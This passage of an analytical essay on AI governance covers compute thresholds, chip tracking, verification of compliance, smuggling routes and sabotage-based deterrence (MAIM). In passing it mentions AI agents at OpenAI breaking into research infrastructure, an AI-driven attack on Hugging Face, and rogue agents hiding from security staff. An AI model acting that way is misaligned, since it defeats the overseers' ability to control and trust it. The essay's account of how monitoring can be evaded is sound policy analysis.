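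A halt would also deprive people of benefits such as new medicines. A 20-year halt would remove two fifths of the period of benefits if one considers the next 50 years, but only 2 percent if one considers the next 1,000. Existing models would remain useful, and Kokotajlo thinks that even with AI frozen at the level of mid-2026, their spread over 20 years would change society about as much as the internet did. The loss is smaller still under Plan A, in which the economy grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Critics could more reasonably complain that the plan is too fast for society than that it is too slow.

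Chatham House finds that countries without leading AI companies are less willing to support strict rules because they fear losing access to advanced AI. The draft offers these countries chips but, at least at first, no vote on the council. Plan A offers them more, since their companies could use published research to catch up. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia, which would host the two powers' vulnerable data centres, as convenient land rather than countries with their own interests. Both proposals depend on countries without leading AI companies more than their voting rules suggest. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, could hold up any system for tracking chips, which gives them the leverage to demand a seat.

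Chatham House expects a lasting agreement only after a crisis makes inaction worse for states than cooperation. The White House Accord fits this pattern. It came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, and its terms were modest because the attack did little damage. A worse incident might produce a stronger agreement, if people could still contain it. Negotiators would then have weeks to settle questions that took years in nuclear arms control, where the START talks lasted nine years. They could save much of that time by agreeing in advance on who may order an inspection and what evidence would end a halt.

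## How compliance could be checked

Verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement keep their promises, can give each side of a trust dilemma enough assurance to hold back, even if it is imperfect. In the simple model of racing with a 20 percent risk, a state holds back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. Suppose the state initially puts that likelihood at 30 percent, and inspectors catch half of all violations and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, its estimate rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46 percent, which is just enough. If losing the race would be so bad that the state needs 71 percent, the inspectors have to catch about 83 percent of violations.

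In a prisoner's dilemma, states need a penalty for cheating, but they can only punish what they detect. If a state gains 5 points by racing alone and the penalty is 20 points, the chance of detection has to be above 25 percent to deter it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives two precedents. States took decades to agree on a ban on chemical weapons because they first wanted a way to verify it. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive will want a way to verify an AI agreement before accepting it, as states did with chemical weapons.

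Inspectors would have to detect hidden chips, forbidden training on chips they know about, and forbidden research that needs hardly any chips. The difficulty depends on how much computing power a violation takes.

### The arithmetic of compute limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval for those above 10^22, and bans retraining an existing model with more than 10^23. It also requires owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

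An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, the draft's standard. If training uses 40 percent of this capacity, a run takes

operations / (number of chips × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) seconds.

The last column of the table uses the threshold in California's SB 53.

| H100 chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
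| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The owner of an undeclared 16-chip cluster could reach the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. Both times are shorter under the draft's own assumptions of 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed, and 50 percent utilization. The cluster would then take 7.3 days to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second.

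The margin also shrinks if training efficiency keeps tripling each year. In three years, a training run would need about 4 × 10^22 operations to match what takes 10^24 today.

| Years from now | Operations that match 10^24 today | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 970 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 320 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 110 |
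| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 68 days | 36 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 23 days | 12 |

Governments could keep up only briefly by lowering the limits. After three years, they would have to cut the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 chips to 0.6 of a chip to preserve the five-year margin. They would soon be monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. This is why the draft also restricts research. If gains were only 1.2-fold a year, then after three years the equivalent run would still take 2.9 years on 16 chips. The threefold figure comes from a study published in 2024, before AI did much of the research, so the current rate could be higher.

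### Finding the chips

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these plants could record every new chip and track it until it is installed in a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even if the compute limits are lowered, because inspectors would track each chip individually and governments could halt production at any plant they could not monitor (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Tracking chips this way requires little new technology, but China would have to admit inspectors to its own growing chip industry.

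Tracking chips from the factory misses those already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. These are probably scattered among many owners, but if they were all in one place and as fast as H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three days.

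A chip could also help prove its location. Modern AI chips contain a secret key that identifies them, so a server at a known location can send a chip a challenge and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think such checks could start within about a year. The network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and Nvidia is already developing the technology. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported chips. The method can't locate chips that are switched off or in transit. An owner can also obscure a chip's location by delaying the replies, or fake it by using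 faster connections.

A cruder check is to ask the owner to deliver particular chips to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If a buyer has diverted 5 percent of its chips, a request for 50 chosen at random has a 92 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip. This check requires a central register of chips, and nobody has tried it.

The draft treaty would create such a register. States would have 120 days to declare their clusters and would update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors would compare the list with what they found on site. Inspection is the most established of these methods, but a determined owner can deceive inspectors. US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors could have exposed the replicas by switching them on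 and querying the chips for their identities.

Inspectors also miss sites that nobody has declared. The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it concentrated on declared facilities. To find hidden data centres, states would look for their cooling equipment and electricity use, but both are less distinctive at smaller sites.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Buildings with similar equipment |
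|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Almost none of the same size |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled units | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial buildings |

States can already use satellites to find large data centres without anyone's permission. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state trying to conceal a site might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records can reveal a large, constant load, but a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can produce the same pattern, and the records belong to utilities in the country under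 suspicion.

About 1,000 chips can complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in a month, and satellites cannot reliably find a site that small. A violator could also split the chips among 63 sites with no more than 16 each. The draft would count these sites as one cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were working together. States would therefore have to rely on chip records and informants to catch the smallest violations, and on satellites to find projects large enough to compete with leading developers.

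### Checking what declared chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the owner is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. The owner will not want to show them its code, data or customers' messages. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check without revealing these:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each computation. This is a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
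2. The owner declares what the chips were doing.
3. The owner sends the code and data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the code and data match the commitments, test whether the computation was allowed, and release only the result.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Otherwise, separate devices could record network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops this approach at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that the two sides do not need a processor they both trust.

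A simpler method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Chips currently exchange far more data when training a large model than when running a finished one, so slow connections would allow ordinary use but make large training runs impractical. New training methods that need less communication would weaken this check, which is one reason the draft restricts research into them.

None of these methods covers undeclared chips. They would also have trouble detecting forbidden research done by a finished model, because the computation looks like any other use of the model from outside. Software could search the model's inputs and outputs for signs of such research, as companies already do for other kinds of misuse, but users could disguise their requests.

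Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. New features inside chips would take several years to design and spread. Developers might build separate devices within several months, though the cost and time to install them everywhere are uncertain. Until then, inspectors could watch the machines in person or make sure that any they could not check stayed off.

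### Catching forbidden research

Research is the hardest activity to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these advances with less computing power than 8 H100s provide, which is half the amount the draft treaty lets anyone keep undeclared. Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

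Inspectors would therefore have to learn about research mainly from people. Of the 28 methods that Scher examines, whistleblowing and intelligence work look best for finding secret projects, and both are ready to use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical plants. Lie detectors are too unreliable to settle a case but might show where to investigate further.

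Informants are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each member of a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 100 has a 63 percent chance of being exposed that year, while a team of 10 has a 10 percent chance. If AI systems do the research, there may be almost nobody to interview. Scher expects AI to do a large share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

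States could also catch secret research when a team tries to test or use its discovery at full scale, which requires a large cluster. Small experiments are not enough, because many ideas that work in them fail in large models. Inspectors could review the code of every large run on declared chips for methods they did not recognise, but they would miss a project that had enough hidden chips for its final training run.

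### Smuggling, rented chips and open models

American export controls have already tested some of these methods, and the results are not reassuring. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving apparently legitimate companies, relabelled goods and transit points in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department has responded by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for US-based companies.

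The owner of a California technology company is accused of helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). At 2025 prices, $300 million would buy about 9,600 H100s, or somewhat fewer if it also had to cover the other server parts. If the accusation is true, a single smuggling operation moved roughly enough chips to complete a run of 10^24 operations in three days. US officials also reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

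These cases are evidence that smuggling happens on a large scale and that investigators sometimes detect it, but they can't be used to estimate what share of smugglers escape. A treaty would have an advantage over export controls, because China would help find smuggled chips instead of receiving them.

Users who rent chips abroad don't need to smuggle them. Location checks don't detect this, because the chips are where they should be and only the user is elsewhere. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access requires a licence for some of these rentals, but enforcing it still depends on establishing who the customer is and what it is doing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors check how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They expect such audits to be moderately effective, though nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

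A customer could also split a large training run into small jobs under different names. Harack and colleagues reply that inspectors need to test only a random sample of small jobs. If they test 1 percent, a run divided into 1,000 jobs is almost certain to have at least one in the sample. If they test 0.1 percent, the chance is 63 percent. But these figures hold only if inspectors can recognise a fragment of a forbidden run.

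Controls on chips also come too late for models that anyone can download. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many of these were open-weight. Nobody can recall the open-weight models, so the draft treaty bans only extensive retraining, with a limit of 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s would take six months to reach that limit. A secret project could therefore start with the best published model, improve it, and use it for further research.

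The open model Kimi K2.7 remained available in June, which weakened the US order against Fable 5. Scher considers restricting AI chips to approved models, but similar locks on films and music have a poor record, and the restriction would work only on chips that inspectors could monitor. Each capable model that developers publish before an agreement gives inspectors more to monitor afterwards.

### Speed and secrecy

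The main political obstacle to inspection is that it exposes secrets, but optimists think better technology can overcome this. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Inspectors would see the result of a test run in a neutral data centre but not the model itself. Armed forces could keep their AI chips in sealed containers at undisclosed locations, where monitoring equipment would check what the chips did without revealing where they were.

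This would answer part of Chatham House's objection that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' models and training methods. But both sides would have to trust the equipment. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither country could rule out hidden functions in a chip made by the other. Separate monitoring devices are easier to trust because they can use older technology that China and the United States could manufacture together. The neutral data centre is a harder problem because it would handle both sides' most valuable secrets, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have to work out how to protect it from everyone.

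Military sites are even harder to check, because the draft treaty allows less physical access to sensitive facilities. This makes the treaty more acceptable to armed forces but gives governments an obvious place to hide a forbidden project. Harack and colleagues expect states to have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of work. An agreement that covered large training runs but not weapons would be much easier to check, as long as the training limits also applied to military data centres.

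The optimists' timetable is also long compared with forecasts of AI progress. Five years of work starting in 2027 would end in 2032, whereas Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Progress on secure monitoring features for chips has been slow so far. A 2024 estimate was that they would take two to five years to develop, and more than a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance.

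An agreement in the next year or two would therefore have to rely on inspectors, cameras, informants and machine shutdowns. These methods are available now, but they reveal more secrets and interrupt more legitimate work than the tools Harack and colleagues hope to build. Sufficiently frightened governments might accept these drawbacks, at least until better tools were ready. Less frightened governments would probably wait for the better tools, and by then a forbidden project might need too few chips for anyone to detect.

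Some of the work can begin before an agreement exists. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the United States could use export controls to test methods a treaty would later need. But China is unlikely to trust a system that Washington designed to keep chips away from it, so the two countries would also have to test some of the equipment together.

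## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that has no agreement with a rival, or suspects the rival of breaking one, could try to disable the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to threaten such sabotage, and want to turn the threat into a stable form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

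One state's superintelligence could endanger every other state, whether or not that state kept control of it. The others therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

1. A state watches its rival's AI projects, at first mainly through espionage.
2. It judges that one of them has crossed a line.
3. It threatens to disable the project.
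4. If the rival carries on, it escalates from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres and power plants, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.
5. At some point the rival backs down, and the two sides negotiate limits and inspections.

Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will behave roughly like this anyway, and they want to make it less dangerous. They recommend that states build data centres far from cities, avoid protecting them so well that only a major attack could stop them, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

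### Seeing a project and drawing a line

Intelligence services can count chips and find large data centres, but learning what the chips are doing is harder. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much as hardware. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

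A state might therefore mistake chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service as evidence of a dangerous project, or overlook a new model design until it is too late. Spies who can judge how dangerous a project is can also steal its methods, so each side has a strong reason to keep out the spies MAIM depends on.

Even insiders can misjudge a project, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. But a spy reading OpenAI employees' messages about the early warning signs might have understood the danger before the company's leaders did.

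A state with good information still has to decide when to act. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, objects that a developer can approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. The events of 2026 support his objection. AI already does much of the research at the leading companies, and there will be no obvious sign when it begins to do all of it.

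Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. This is a good argument that vague threats can deter extreme acts, but it is less helpful to officials who must decide whether a gradual change has gone far enough to justify an attack.

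Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. A state would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but it may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would delay some of the benefits of AI as well as the dangers.

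### What sabotage can achieve

AI projects are currently easy to damage. They depend on a fragile supply chain and on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to move underground. Many AI companies also have weak security. If OpenAI's own agents could break into its research infrastructure, a capable foreign intelligence service probably could too.

Sabotage can damage a project without stopping it. Developers can restore a version of a model from before an attack. The Stuxnet worm, which physically damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis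 had seen by April 2025, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly.

Whether a delay is enough to deter a racer depends on what it loses. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a 5 percent risk of losing control, a state that races alone expects a payoff of 5, compared with 0 if both sides hold back. Suppose its rival disables the project in time with probability d, which leaves the racer with −5 because it has wasted its investment. Racing alone is then worth

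5(1 − d) − 5d = 5 − 10d

so the state should hold back if d is above 50 percent. The next table assumes that, once AI takes over the research, the rival has a 20 percent chance each month of detecting and disabling the project.

| Time from automated research to superintelligence | Chance of sabotage in time | Payoff from racing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 4.5 |
| 1 month | 20% | 3.0 |
| 3 months | 49% | 0.1 |
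| 6 months | 74% | −2.4 |
| 10 months | 89% | −3.9 |

Deterrence fails here if the project takes less than about 3.1 months. If the rival first spends two months working out what is happening and deciding what to do, the project has to take at least 5.1 months for deterrence to work. Abecassis worries that automated research could move too quickly for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Drawing the line earlier would help. If the rival can start looking for and disabling the project a year before AI takes over the research, even a one-month takeoff gives it 13 months to act, and the chance of stopping the project rises to 95 percent.

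The result also depends on sabotage leaving the racer worse off than holding back would. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state is about as badly off giving up a project as losing it to an attack. If so, the sabotaged state gets 0 instead of −5, and racing is worth 5(1 − d), so it is never worse than holding back. The threat also fails if half of all sabotaged projects recover and still earn their owners 5.

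Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have a clearer idea of its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to buy time, but it does not show that nobody would bid for dominance.

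### The risk of war

The threat of sabotage is credible only if a state would rather carry it out than let the project succeed. In the same example, a state that holds back while its rival races has an expected payoff of −14. If sabotage always works but may start a war as bad as losing control of a superintelligence (−90), it is worthwhile when the chance of war is below 14/90, or about 16 percent. If sabotage works only half the time, the limit falls to about 8 percent.

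States may also sabotage harmless projects because they can't be sure which ones are dangerous. If a state thinks reliable sabotage carries a 5 percent chance of war, it should sabotage a project once it is 32 percent sure that the project is dangerous, assuming that it loses nothing if a harmless project continues. At that level of confidence, about two out of three attacks would hit harmless projects. With a 1 percent chance of war, the state needs to be only 6 percent sure. Covert sabotage could therefore become routine, even between states that want to avoid war.

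Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state can also use threats to deter sabotage. The 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such American warnings as evidence that vague threats work, but if the warnings protect the American power grid, they may also protect American data centres. The United States could strengthen that protection by promising massive retaliation and dispersing its chips.

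Critics often compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on pre-emption, so the saboteur does not have to survive a first strike, and the victim does not even have to know who attacked it. This answers some of the objections, but it also removes a major reason for patience. In a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if its value exceeds

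(I + (1 − π)D)/π

where I is the cost of striking, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I is 1 and D is 100, the threshold is 102 when π is 50 percent and 910 when it is 10 percent. The better the enemy can retaliate, the safer it is for both sides to wait. A state whose rival has already built an obedient superintelligence may have no way to retaliate, so it has to act earlier and on poorer evidence. Each side also knows that the other is under this pressure, which is why Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

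The danger of sabotage depends on the weapons used. Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over a race, warn that better security may eventually make cyberattacks and covert sabotage ineffective, leaving only missiles. One way to avoid this is to deliberately leave data centres open to foreign hackers, but the same weaknesses could help a thief steal a model or help rogue agents inside the company hide from its security staff.

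### Getting back to bargaining

Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as a route to an agreement, because governments are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason. But sabotage could also continue indefinitely. In the simplest of Root's models of the United States and China, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium even though mutual cooperation brings the most growth. Allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the contest less stable.

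In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that sabotage would restrain the United States. Delaney sees a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The first two estimates imply a 42 percent chance of a delay of at least six months, so Delaney considers serious sabotage much more likely than sabotage followed by an American retreat. China would improve the odds of a settlement by also limiting its own AI development, since the United States would be very unlikely to accept limits while China raced ahead.

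In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States protected and dispersed its data centres and made the rest of society more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an opponent's AI-enabled forces, without restricting the pace of progress.

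Mazarr would protect data centres so that nobody is tempted to attack them, while under MAIM that protection looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. Which strategy is better depends largely on the speed of takeoff. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would leave no single moment when a state had to attack or surrender. If it arrived within days, sabotage would probably come too late. MAIM is most useful between these extremes, when a lead takes months to become decisive. Resilience would help against rogue AI and terrorists at any speed, but it would not by itself stop a developer from losing control of its own system.

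### Letting many states stop a project

Under basic MAIM, the states able to sabotage a project decide when to do it. A multi-sovereign version would divide this power between an international compute authority and its member states. The authority would concentrate most frontier chips in a few monitored sites and supervise AI development there. If a member broke the rules, the authority could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general.

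Member states would also have remote switches for the chips, and a minority of perhaps 30 percent could use them even if the authority objected. This would avoid the deadlock possible under the draft treaty. In extreme cases, a state with suitable weapons could still attack a site on its own. The sites would be in remote areas to limit casualties. The threat of attack would also restrain the authority if somebody captured it or it abused its position.

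Giving more states the power to halt a project makes a real danger harder to hide but a false alarm more likely. Suppose ten states, judging independently, each have a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and a 50 percent chance of recognising a real danger.

| Members needed for a halt | Harmless project halted | Dangerous project halted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99.9% |
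| 3 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 6 | Less than 0.001% | 38% |

Requiring three members to agree works well here because it prevents most false alarms and still catches almost every real danger. The advantage shrinks if several members rely on the same faulty intelligence, and three members could also halt a project just because they were falling behind. Concentrating the chips makes any mistake more harmful, because a false alarm could interrupt services in many countries at once.

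Letting members attack alone recreates the problem in the table's first row, with missiles instead of a switch. If only three of the ten members have the weapons to attack, and each has the same 5 percent chance of wrongly seeing a reason to attack a harmless project, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one will make this mistake. Requiring members to try the shared switches first would give the others time to correct the mistake, but a state that believed it had only days left might not wait.
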